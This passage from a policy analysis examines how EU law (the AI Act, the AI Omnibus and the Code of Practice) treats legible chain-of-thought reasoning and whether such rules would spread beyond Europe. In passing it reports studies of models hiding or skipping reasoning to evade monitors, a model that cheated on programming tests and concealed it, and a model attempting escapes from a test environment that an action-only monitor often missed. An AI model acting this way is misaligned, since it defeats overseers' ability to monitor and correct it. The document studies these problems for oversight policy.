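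Scholars disagree about how much pressure the EU exerts through adequacy decisions. *Global Data Privacy* (Schwartz 2019) questions the common picture of the EU as "the world's privacy cop" and describes adequacy talks as collaborative. Japan, for example, drew up its own list of countries to which Japanese data could flow. Far more countries have passed data protection laws than have received an adequacy decision, so the prospect of receiving one can't fully explain why countries passed these laws. Siegmann and Anderljung think the European model itself attracted most governments.

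For years, the United States secured easier transfers of personal data from the EU without passing a national privacy law. It negotiated two special arrangements with the European Commission, but the EU's highest court struck down the first in 2015 and the second in 2020 because American protection was not equivalent to the EU's. Even so, the first, Safe Harbor, had some influence on companies. By 2015, 4,500 American companies had publicly committed to its principles.

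Some scholars argue that part of the credit belongs to the Council of Europe, a Strasbourg-based organisation separate from the EU, and prefer to speak of a "Strasbourg effect". The Council opened a binding data protection treaty, Convention 108, for signature in 1981. The EU's first data protection law, the Data Protection Directive, came fourteen years later and drew on it. Countries outside the Council have joined the treaty, and by 2018 all 126 national privacy laws then in force shared its ten core elements.

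In a 2012 study, Greenleaf examined 33 privacy laws from outside Europe for ten features that the EU's directive had added and that appeared in neither Convention 108 nor the guidelines of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Nineteen of the laws had at least seven of those features, and thirteen had at least nine. Convention 108 seems to have supplied the foundations, and many governments then added specifically EU features. European privacy standards had been spreading for 37 years when the GDPR took effect, which makes them a slower and less dramatic precedent for spreading AI rules than the GDPR's reputation suggests.

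A law modelled on the GDPR may also differ from it on the most important points. California's 2018 privacy act has much in common with the GDPR, but it lets companies sell and share people's data until those people opt out, whereas companies in the EU must ask first. Yu and colleagues found the most tracking in California and Australia. China's 2021 privacy law shows European influence but, according to Siegmann and Anderljung, completely exempts the public sector.

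Enforcement of data protection laws varies as much as their text. By March 2026, European authorities had issued 833 fines totalling about €3 billion to companies that handled data without a sufficient legal basis. Yu and colleagues found no major enforcement action in India, Singapore or South Africa. Switzerland aligned its law with the GDPR in 2023. *Automated Boilerplate* (2025), a study of Swiss privacy policies, notes that researchers still know little about what laws modelled on the GDPR achieve.

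### Chemicals, metals and hate speech

The contrast between the chemical industry, which carried EU rules abroad, and the more regional metal industry suggests that companies with international customers are more likely to spread EU rules. Popular websites also serve visitors everywhere, but many didn't extend the rules to visitors outside the EU, probably because separating markets costs them little. A website can check where a visitor is and load a different set of trackers, while a chemical company may have to run separate production to make a non-compliant version of a product.

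In 2016, the large platforms agreed a code of conduct on online hate speech with the European Commission. Unlike the changes to tracking, they applied it worldwide, although it was voluntary even inside the EU. The small number of companies made a common standard easier, but it probably also helped that people in different countries read the same posts. A platform that deletes a post only in Europe still has to defend leaving it up elsewhere, whereas an American can't see that a German visiting the same page has fewer trackers.

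### What carries over to AI

The GDPR and AI rules affect many of the same companies, so some of the lessons should transfer. Companies are most likely to voluntarily extend duties that cost little, such as the notices and reports described earlier, to users outside Europe. Large companies that care about their reputation are the most likely to do this, though they may later withdraw the measures if no law prevents it. A company's announcement of a worldwide policy is weak evidence until someone has checked what users outside Europe get.

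Other parts of the GDPR's record depend on features that AI rules may lack. Siegmann and Anderljung noted that the draft AI Act had no equivalent of adequacy decisions, so a government that copied it would not gain free flow of data in return. Crum adds that the GDPR addressed a fairly well-understood harm and could build on privacy laws from before the internet, whereas regulators are still uncertain what the main risks of AI are. He also thinks regulation may be more useful to AI companies than it was to earlier digital businesses, because it could help them win customers' trust. That would favour a worldwide standard, and Frankenreiter's finding about large websites suggests that concern for reputation can influence companies even when cost gives them no reason to act.

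Siegmann and Anderljung expected the GDPR to be a favourable case for the Brussels effect because companies collect and organise data at an early stage, which should make it expensive to keep two systems. Later evidence suggests that keeping systems separate was easier than they assumed, at least for websites. A website owner can decide which trackers to load when a visitor arrives, and can limit a right to Europeans with a sentence in a privacy policy.

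A limit on how an AI model reasons would be harder to confine to one region if companies had to build it in during training, but it could also lose them customers elsewhere by making the model slower or weaker. The GDPR mostly governs what companies do with data and seldom makes a product less capable. An email service works just as well for someone who has the right to erase her account, so customers outside Europe had little reason to leave a company that gave them the right too. The GDPR therefore offers almost no evidence on how companies would weigh lost customers against the price of training a second model.

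## What EU law now requires about readable reasoning

Unlike the GDPR, the AI Act governs AI systems themselves. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, one reason for the Act is that people often can't find out why an AI system made a decision, such as rejecting a job applicant. The Act requires notices to users, reports to regulators and explanations. No provision requires a model to reason in a way that humans can follow, although the duties on high-risk systems and the most capable models come close.

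The Act gives different duties to the *provider*, the company that develops a system or model and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, an organisation that uses the system in its work. If a software firm sells a credit-scoring system to a bank, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Either can be outside the EU. *Deciphering the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, explains that the final Act kept the draft's rule on foreign systems whose output is used in the EU. The Act does not apply to military systems, and it is less clear how far it covers systems that a company keeps for its own use.

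| Provision | Kind of rule | Who owes what to whom | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 50 | User notice | Providers and deployers disclose to the public that a system or its content is AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 13 | Information for the deployer, with some limits on design | Providers of high-risk systems give deployers instructions and output they can interpret | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
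| Article 14 | Closest to a limit on the model | Providers design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them | Same as Article 13 |
| Article 86 | Explanation | Deployers explain a decision to the person it affects | 2 August 2026 on paper, probably 2 December 2027 in practice |
| Article 53 | Regulator report | Developers of general-purpose models document them for the AI Office and for companies that build on them | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for older models |
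| Article 55 | Regulator report, with a duty to reduce risks | Developers of the most capable models assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents to the AI Office | Same as Article 53 |

The maximum fine for breaching any of these articles except Article 86 is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €25 billion, the maximum is €750 million.

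### Notices and labels

Article 50 applies to any system of the types it covers, however low the risk. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), another law firm's briefing, sets out the duties. A company that provides a chatbot must make sure users know they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a way that software can detect, for example with a watermark. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, and anyone using emotion-recognition software must inform the people exposed to it. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) adds that deployers must disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. Providers whose systems were already on the market had a few extra months, until 2 December 2026, to start marking content.

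National authorities enforce most of these duties. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, enforces them instead when one company or corporate group built both the system and its underlying model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT.

The European Commission counts AI agents among the systems that must identify themselves as AI. An agent that phones a hotel to book a room would have to tell the receptionist that it was AI. It would not have to reveal why it had chosen that hotel, and its reasoning could be unreadable to everyone, including its developer.

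### Information and oversight for high-risk systems

The Act has two groups of high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, exam grading and safety functions in critical infrastructure. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Latham & Watkins note that a system on the Annex III list is exempt from the high-risk rules if it only performs a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for a human assessment, unless it profiles people.

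Under Article 13, providers must design high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately", according to the European Commission's *Article 13* page. They must also supply instructions covering the system's accuracy, foreseeable risks and human oversight measures. "Where applicable", the instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps to explain its output. That qualification suggests that a provider must describe any explanation tool the system has, but may not have to build one.

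Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, according to the *Article 14* page of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, resist relying on it too much, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it.

These two articles come closest in the Act to a legibility requirement because they regulate how a company builds the system. But they focus on its output. A credit-scoring system that gave a score and the five factors that lowered it most would probably let a bank "interpret" the result, even if nobody could follow the model's calculations.

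The case for a stricter reading is stronger for AI agents. Suppose an agent controls part of a city's water supply and takes hundreds of small steps an hour. A supervisor who sees each step but not the plan behind them may not notice a problem until the damage is done, so effective oversight might require a readable plan. The provider could reply that it limits what the agent can do and requires a human to approve any dangerous step, and neither article rules out that answer.

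The high-risk rules also leave out many agents that developers worry about. An agent running an ordinary firm's servers, like the one described earlier, would probably not count as high-risk, because those servers are not critical infrastructure.

### What the AI Omnibus postponed

Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. Providers of Annex III systems originally had to comply by 2 August 2026 and providers of regulated products a year later. The AI Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first original deadline.

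The European Parliament and Council said they delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards that would help companies comply and the national bodies that would check compliance were both late. Companies had a good case for more time, since a provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the law, and without the standards it would have had to guess how much transparency was "sufficient".

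The Omnibus also clarified an exemption for systems already on the market. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can keep selling that type afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A hiring tool that first went on sale in November 2027 could therefore remain as opaque as it was. The exemption may not last long for products built on large language models, since companies often replace the underlying model. However, the Act doesn't fully settle which changes are significant. Systems that public authorities will use must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

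The Omnibus moved the high-risk requirements for machinery into the EU's existing machinery rules, which the Commission must amend by August 2028. It did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models. From 2 December 2026, it also bans AI tools for making non-consensual intimate images, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover.

### Explanations of individual decisions

According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from a deployer that has relied on a high-risk system to make a decision about them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers the uses in Annex III except critical infrastructure, and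 only where other EU law does not already provide such a right.

A rejected loan applicant could use Article 86 of the AI Act to learn that her existing debts counted most against her. The bank would not have to show her the model's chain of thought or let her test whether its explanation was accurate. A court might hold that an explanation which misstates the real reasons isn't "meaningful". The bank would then need evidence about how the model worked, and it may not have any if it bought the system from another company.

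The right also probably covers no systems until December 2027. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* page gives 2 August 2026 as the right's starting date, which the Omnibus did not change. But the Omnibus did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk.

The Act's list of breaches that carry the €15 million or 3% fine does not include Article 86, so penalties for breaching it mostly depend on national law. The Omnibus made an exception for systems the AI Office supervises, allowing the Office to impose that fine for breaches of any provision. The exception covers a deployer only if the deployer, or another company in its group, also provides the system, which would rarely be true of a bank.

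### Duties on general-purpose models

Articles 53 and 55 apply to general-purpose AI models themselves, whatever people use them for. Article 53 requires developers to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for a *general-purpose AI model with systemic risk*, the Act's category for the most capable models. The Act presumes a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

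According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, the extra duties require developers to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and tampering. Article 55 does not mention chains of thought, and CSET describes the Act as "relatively vague" about how developers should carry out these duties.

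The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document written by independent experts and published by the Commission in July 2025, gives more detail. Its Safety and Security chapter covers systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page includes the text and a statement by the experts who led the drafting. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the systemic-risk duties, and warned that hundreds of models could pass the training threshold within a few years unless the Commission updated it.

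### Where the Code mentions chains of thought

The Code's strongest provision on chains of thought is Measure 3.5, which requires signatories to give enough independent outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market, including its chains of thought "if available". Evaluators must also have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories can skip these requirements for a model that is no riskier than one that has already been through the process.

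The measure is useful because many developers hide the full chain of thought from users. An evaluator with access to it could check whether the text was readable and whether it matched what the model did. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. Outsiders could therefore challenge a developer's account of its own model.

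Measure 3.5 also lists ways for the company itself to monitor a model after release, including monitoring parts of the model that outsiders cannot see, such as hidden chains of thought. Signatories must "take into account" these methods, but they don't have to use them all. A company that never looked at its model's hidden reasoning would at least need to be able to explain why it had chosen other methods.

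Measure 5.1 requires signatories to take appropriate steps to reduce the risks from their models. Its examples include "emerging" techniques for making chain-of-thought reasoning transparent, and filtering out training data that might teach a model to write unfaithful chains of thought. Filtering avoids the danger, described earlier, of penalising what a model writes.

Measure 7.5 deals with legibility most directly. Before releasing a model, a signatory must give the AI Office a *Model Report* explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. The report must contain any information the AI Office needs to understand material changes in the risks. One example is information about whether safeguards still work, "e.g. if the model's chain-of-thought is less legible by humans".

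The Code's glossary distinguishes readable reasoning from faithful reasoning. It suggests that developers could support the validity of their evaluations with reasoning traces that are both legible to evaluators and representative of the model's "inner workings". The Code does not require such traces, and it sets no standard for either quality.

### What an example commits a company to

An example in the Code shows what a general duty may cover, but does not create a separate duty. The company still has to decide whether the general duty applies. Under Measure 7.5, that depends on whether the change is material to the risks and relevant to how companies manage them.

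If a new model's reasoning is slightly terser than the old model's but a monitor reading it catches just as much misbehaviour, the developer could reasonably leave the change out of its report. An omission would be very hard to defend if a third of the text became gibberish and the monitor began to miss sabotage attempts that it used to catch. The Code describes almost exactly the second case, and signatories have agreed to interpret its measures in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk.

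Between these extremes, the company has a lot of discretion. The Code does not define "legible", choose a measure of it, or specify which earlier model the new one should be compared with. A developer could let legibility decline slightly with every release and argue each time that the change was too small to matter. The 0-to-4 score that Davies and Bearman propose would make this harder, because the AI Office could track it over several releases.

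The wording matters because the glossary defines "including" as introducing the minimum a signatory must cover. The list in Measure 7.5 is instead headed "Examples of such information are", which sets no such minimum.

Other measures may matter more to a company that relies on reading its model's reasoning for safety. The Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to describe every safety measure they use and its limitations, test how well their safeguards work, and consider how likely that is to change. A developer that cited chain-of-thought monitoring as a safeguard would therefore have to report its weaknesses, even if it never used the example in Measure 7.5.

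Signatories to the Code may proceed with a model only if they have judged its risks acceptable, and they must list the conditions under which that judgement would no longer hold. If the judgement depended on readable reasoning and the reasoning became unreadable, the developer would have to update its report and either add other safeguards or restrict the model. In that situation, the Code comes close to requiring readable reasoning. But the developer is free to choose a different safeguard from the start, and the rule gives it some reason to do so, since it might later have to explain breaking a promise to keep reasoning readable.

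OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how the reporting duty might work. OpenAI disclosed a loss of monitorability, which is the kind of change Measure 7.5 describes. Because OpenAI signed the Code, disclosing this publicly did not remove its duty to inform the AI Office.

The AI Office should receive this information early. A signatory can ask to deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days late, but must immediately provide an interim version that includes the material changes covered by Measure 7.5. It must normally update the report every six months for its most capable models. The public may see much less, because signatories need only publish a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET criticised this limit on public scrutiny.

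### What the Code binds companies to do

The Code applies only to companies that signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A developer that didn't sign must still comply with Articles 53 and 55, but can demonstrate compliance in another way. It could argue, for example, that it controls its models' risks by limiting what they can do and doesn't need to report on their reasoning.

In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. CSET wrote in 2025 that signatories would enjoy a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators would assume a company following the Code was complying with the Act. The text of the Omnibus contradicts this. It describes such codes as having "limited legal effect" and states that they do not grant a presumption of conformity.

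The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve the Code through an implementing act, a binding measure that CSET had expected it to adopt. The Commission can still judge the Code adequate, and has done so, but that does not make the Code's measures binding on companies that did not sign it. A signatory that failed to report a loss of legibility would break its commitment under the Code, but the AI Office would probably have to show that the company had also breached the Act in order to fine it.

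### The AI Office's powers

The duties on new general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office had no power to enforce them. Wilson Sonsini explains that since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and require developers to reduce risks. In serious cases, it can ask a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can also impose fines, including for refusing a request or giving inaccurate information.

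These powers apply whether or not a developer signed the Code. If the AI Office suspected that a model's reasoning had become unreadable, it could presumably ask for samples or test the model itself. This may be its only way to learn how readable the reasoning is in models from developers that did not sign.

The AI Office has said it prefers to hold "technical compliance dialogues" with developers before using its formal powers. In August, the law firm Wilson Sonsini found it hard to predict how the Office would use those powers, although the EU's data protection and fundamental rights bodies were pressing for strong enforcement. Companies and regulators may therefore discuss disagreements about legibility mostly in private.

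The Omnibus gave the AI Office further powers over AI systems for which it is the responsible authority, as distinct from the models underneath them. It can inspect a company's premises in the EU and order the company to explain how a system works and to keep relevant data. To force compliance, it can charge up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with an annual turnover of €25 billion, this would be up to about €3.4 million a day. It must publish its decisions when it finds that a system broke the rules.

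The AI Office may be constrained more by its capacity than by its legal powers. The experts who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and said staff were too busy with urgent deadlines to follow developments at the frontier. Judging whether a chain of thought has become less legible, and whether this affects safety, requires staff who can test models. The Omnibus calls for the AI Office to have adequate resources but doesn't set a number.

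### Could the existing rules require legible reasoning?

A lawyer could try to argue that the general duty to reduce systemic risk requires readable reasoning. Signatories of the Code accept that they will often have to use at least the state of the art in managing risks. If that includes reading a model's reasoning, a developer that trains a model to reason in ways people can't read has arguably fallen below that standard.

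The Code's wording makes this argument difficult. Signatories can use other methods that achieve equal or better safety, and outside evaluators get access to chains of thought only "if available". The drafters evidently expected that some models might not have any, so it would be odd to read the Code as requiring readable reasoning from every model.

The EU could still add a requirement without amending the Act. Standards for Articles 13 and 14 could specify that the overseer of a high-risk agent must be able to read the agent's plan before it acts. Companies could comply with the Act in other ways, but many would follow the standard for the legal protection it offers. The drafters also recommended reviewing the chapter regularly, for example every two years. A revision could turn Measure 7.5's example into a fixed duty to measure and report legibility. It could also set a minimum level,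 although developers that objected could decline to sign the revised Code.

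## Which legibility rules a company could confine to Europe

If the EU tightened its rules in one of these ways, AI companies would have to decide whether to give customers in other countries the stricter version too. That decision would depend largely on which part of the product had to change. The change might be to the interface, which customers see, or to the software behind it, which passes requests to the model and checks or rewrites the answers. Changing the model itself requires more training. In *initial training*, the model learns to predict vast amounts of text, and repeating this stage is very expensive. *Later training* adjusts a model that already works, for example to make it follow instructions better.

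The table applies this to the four kinds of rule. It splits the limit on the model in two because making written reasoning readable is very different from making the model write its reasoning down.

| Rule | Where the company makes the change | Cost of a second version | What the compliant version loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| User notice | Interface | Almost nothing | Little |
| Explanation | Interface or surrounding software | Low | Little, unless it exposes the raw reasoning |
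| Regulator report | Nowhere, since the report only describes the model | A whole second model | Nothing, apart from any bad publicity |
| Limit: written reasoning must be readable | Later training | Probably low | Some speed, and perhaps some capability |
| Limit: important reasoning must be in writing | Initial training | Very high | Possibly a lot of capability |

### Notices and explanations

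The requirement to notify users is the easiest to confine, because a company only has to show Europeans one more line of text. Siegmann and Anderljung still saw a modest chance that companies would show the notice to everyone. Customers may find a chatbot less satisfying once they know it is one, but they may also think a company is dishonest if it removes the notice outside Europe. The Brookings commentary on the draft law expressed more confidence that notices would spread beyond Europe.

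California's 2018 Bot Disclosure Act is a possible test of whether companies confine such rules to one jurisdiction. It requires websites with more than ten million American visitors a month to tell Californians when they are dealing with a bot. Some commentators expected companies to apply it elsewhere, but by 2022 nobody had published a study of whether they did. Because a separate version for other places costs so little, whether companies extend the disclosure probably depends more on what customers consider honest than on engineering.

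Explanations are nearly as easy to confine to Europe, since a separate tool can produce them. Siegmann and Anderljung also expected credit-scoring rules to spread less than rules on medical devices, because lending markets are more regional.

Developers of general-purpose models already treat the display of reasoning as a setting. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the controls that AI companies offer, reports that Anthropic can return a model's reasoning in full, summarize it or leave it out, and that the default differs between models. OpenAI shows summaries and how much text is hidden. If Europe required developers to show users a summary, they would have to change a default for European accounts.

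Showing the raw reasoning would harm the company more, since rivals could use it to train their own models, as Davies and Bearman point out. But a rival could read it through a European account, so a company that complied in Europe would gain little protection by hiding the reasoning elsewhere.

A rule requiring companies to show users the chain of thought could also change the model. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* makes no recommendation for or against showing it, because doing so might put developers under legal and reputational pressure to train the reasoning to "look safe". The reasoning would then be a worse guide to what the model was doing. If the European and American products shared a model, the American product would have the same less reliable reasoning, even if it didn't display it.

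### Reports on a model sold everywhere

A company that sells one model worldwide can't report to the AI Office on the European copy alone, because the copies are identical. Building a second model would cost far more than the paperwork.

The paperwork is fairly light. Davies and Bearman list five things a developer should disclose. One is access for qualified outsiders to the raw chain of thought and to details of the model's design. The others are measurements: how readable the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how much harmful behaviour gets past the monitor, and how much better a monitor does when it reads the reasoning as well as the actions. They found each of the five in published material from at least one of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but no company covered them all. So the measurements are feasible, and the cost of making them doesn't rise with the number of countries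 where the model is sold.

In this case, only information about the model can spread beyond Europe, and only if someone publishes it. A confidential filing in Brussels doesn't help a regulator in Canada. A company might still prefer one public document to several private ones, particularly if its customers ask for the information.

Reporting could also affect the model itself. According to Davies and Bearman, most leading developers seem to think monitorability matters, but each may hesitate to accept the trade-offs of preserving it without knowing that its competitors will do the same. Shared reporting would give them that assurance. The record so far is discouraging. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that OpenAI's chief scientist had co-authored the 2025 paper asking developers to evaluate and report monitorability, and had warned against a race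 to give it up. OpenAI's disclosure about GPT-6 Astra drew heavy criticism, including questions from a US senator, but the company did not withdraw the model.

### A limit on the model, in numbers

The invented company earns €20 billion a year outside the EU and would pay €10 million a year to comply there as well. Suppose the EU required AI agents to reason in text that a supervisor can follow, and that this made the model slower and a little less capable. Selling that model everywhere would cost the company 5% of its earnings outside the EU, or €1 billion a year, plus the €10 million for compliance, for a total of €1.01 billion.

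The company compares this with D, which depends on how it makes the second version. All the figures are invented, but the kinds of differences between them are realistic.

| How the company makes the second version | D per year | Break-even loss | Cheaper choice at a 5% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second model in the earlier example | €300 million | 1.45% | Two versions |
| Its own €2 billion training run, every year | €2 billion | 9.95% | One version |
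| Its own €2 billion training run, every two years | €1 billion | 4.95% | Two versions, narrowly |
| Later training on a base model that both versions share | €50 million | 0.2% | Two versions |

At €300 million, the company again sells two versions. If the second version needs its own €2 billion run, the company applies the European rule outside Europe too, because it would rather lose €1 billion in sales than pay for the run. This effect is stronger for models with shorter lives, since the company has to pay for the second run more often. If both versions can share a base model, however, the rule stays in Europe.

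The company could also leave the EU. If Europe brought in 15% of its worldwide sales, that would be about €3.5 billion a year. If a second version costs €2 billion, the company could stay most cheaply by selling one version everywhere and losing €1.01 billion outside Europe. A 30% profit margin on European sales, after the cost of complying there, would yield €1.06 billion and just cover this loss. At 25%, the company would do better to withdraw. A rule that is too expensive to confine to Europe may therefore lead a company to withdraw its product, whereas a company that can adapt a shared model for €50 million has little reason to leave.

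### Making a readable version from a shared model

The case for the €50 million row depends on whether later training can make a model's reasoning readable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that it can. Companies like short chains of thought because every word takes computing time, but a model trained to be brief may skip steps that a monitor needs. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, to be brief, then tried to make its reasoning easier to monitor again without losing the savings in computing time.

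Their method rewards the model when its chain of thought affects its answer. The model writes several chains for the same question, each followed by an answer. The researchers then calculate how probable one of those answers is after its own chain, and how probable it is on average after all the chains. The reward is the logarithm of the ratio between these two probabilities, divided by the length of the answer. If the probabilities are 80% and 40%, for example, the logarithm is log 2, or about 0.69, before the division. If the chains had no effect on the answer, it would be equally probable after any of them, so the ratio would be 1 and the reward would be zero.

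A penalty discourages the model from changing which answers follow from a given chain of thought, so it has no incentive to invent a private code. Training doesn't use a monitor, so the model gets no practice at fooling one.

An AI judge then scored the chains from 0 to 4 for readability and completeness. On a set of difficult science questions, training for brevity had lowered the average from 3.79 to 3.48. The repair recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the savings in length. It recovered only 42% on a broad exam and 24% on competition mathematics, but it didn't make the model worse at either. A second experiment used a small model that had learned to cheat on programming tests and conceal it. After the repair, the model cheated much less often, and a monitor reading its reasoning caught 37.4% of the cheating, up from 1.4%.

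These models are weaker than the ones companies sell, and the first had lost little readability. Still, the method only adds a stage of post-training, which should cost far less than training a new base model. If it works at scale, a company could sell a readable version of its model in Europe and the terse version everywhere else.

Better methods would lower L as well as D. If the readable version became almost as fast and capable as the terse one, the company might not bother with two. But if a second version cost €50 million, the remaining gap between them would have to cost the company no more than 0.2% of sales.

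### Reasoning that the model never writes down

A rule that covered only the text a model writes would miss whatever the model works out without writing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* explains why models have needed to write out their reasoning. Nearly all leading models use a design called the transformer, in which information passes up through a fixed stack of layers each time the model produces a piece of text. A result from the top of the stack can get back to the bottom only if the model writes it down and reads it again. Long chains of steps therefore have to pass through the text, much as most people need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers. Models can work through short chains without writing, and better models can work through longer ones.

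*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. One test measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. No model tested earlier had got beyond problems that would take about 6 minutes.

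Much of this ability appears to come from initial training. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for OpenAI's finding that models with lower *perplexity*, which are better at predicting text, can do more without writing. A model's design also matters. For example, a *looped transformer* runs information through the same layers several times before writing anything, which allows more steps between words. Davies and Bearman mention press reports that Astra works this way, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this.

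Suppose the EU required agents to write down the reasoning behind their important decisions. Anwar and colleagues trained models to depend more on what they wrote, but the training probably doesn't remove their ability to reason without writing. To be sure of removing it, a company might need an older design or a base model that predicts text less well, so it would be selling something like last year's model. L might then be well above 5%, and above 9.95% the invented company would pay even for a second €2 billion run, or leave Europe. A high duplication cost makes a rule more likely to spread only if the compliant product stays reasonably competitive.

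### Passing the test without meeting the purpose

A company could avoid this expense by training its European version to write clear, orderly steps, which would satisfy a readability score, while the model still did part of the work without writing it down.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores a model's written reasoning on legibility and on coverage, meaning whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to produce the answer. A model that jumped from the question straight to the right number would score badly on coverage, however clear its sentences were. The paper distinguishes both scores from faithfulness, and a model could write out a complete argument that it hadn't used.

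*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports monitoring failures even on tasks that the model couldn't do without its chain of thought. It also notes that a model could get a perfect score on its measure by naming every factor as influential. A lawyer advising a company on a similar legal test would notice the same loophole. Longer reasoning isn't reliably easier to monitor either. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compared models running four and eight loops, and found no significant correlation between changes in the length of their reasoning and changes in how well a monitor could use it.

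Models are also getting better at controlling what they write. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented that difficulty as reassuring for safety. By December, the UK institute's tests showed that recent models left out content more reliably than older ones when researchers told them to, though 凤凰网科技 notes that they found this hard to keep up over tens of thousands of words. The tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often a model would do this unprompted.

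Regulators could look beyond a model's written reasoning. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wants companies to publish externally verified information on how much complex reasoning their models' designs allow outside the chain of thought. This would show whether unwritten reasoning was possible, but not whether it had happened in a given case.

Another option is to test the model and its monitor together. A comment in the forum discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* (neuralese is reasoning in the network's internal numbers instead of words) proposes checking whether a model could fool its monitor if it tried its best. A developer that failed the test would have to stop scaling up its models until it improved the monitor or undid the change that made the model harder to read.

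The proposal is harder to game than a readability score, but it could be easier to confine to Europe. A company that passed by improving the monitor would have changed only the software around the model, and it could use that monitor for European customers alone. The monitor would have to work well. 凤凰网科技 describes one of the institute's simulations, in which a monitor that saw only actions failed to stop 45% of the escapes that Claude Mythos 5.2 attempted from a weakly protected test environment, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The researchers had turned off the model's safeguards, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try.

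### What readable reasoning costs

In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo call the cost of keeping models monitorable the "monitorability tax". They warn that models that don't reason in human language might perform about as well for less money, so a developer that kept its models' reasoning readable could lose business to one that didn't.

Estimates of the tax differ widely. *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (2026) suggests that approaches similar to its own have drawbacks equivalent to only a few percentage points in cost, but that is a guess about a design nobody has built at full scale. Davies and Bearman think that dropping language altogether could bring significant gains in efficiency and capability. A co-author of the policy report wrote in *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* that technical researchers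 still needed to find out how large the gains were likely to be.

Experiments on small models don't suggest a fixed tradeoff between monitorability and capability. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found only a weak and variable relationship between the two. In one model, they rose together on mathematics but moved in opposite directions on other tasks. In another, they moved in opposite directions on mathematics. Training the smaller of these models to follow instructions made it highly monitorable but substantially worse at its tasks.

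None of these studies measured sales, so converting their results into L takes some guesswork. Suppose a readable model costs 3% more to run, and the invented company spends half its revenue on computing and absorbs the increase. It would lose 1.5% of its revenue outside Europe, or €300 million a year. That is just enough to justify a second version that costs €300 million, but far too little to justify one that costs €2 billion. The loss from reduced capability is harder to estimate, because a customer who wants an agent to finish a job may switch entirely if a rival's agent succeeds slightly more often.

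Developers seem willing to give up some capability for legibility. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that, all else being equal, companies avoid training chains of thought to "look nice". It suggests that a company might turn down a change that made a model slightly more capable but much less legible, though other considerations may override this. OpenAI made the opposite choice with GPT-6 Astra, accepting less legibility for better performance, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026).

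### If buyers prefer a model they can check

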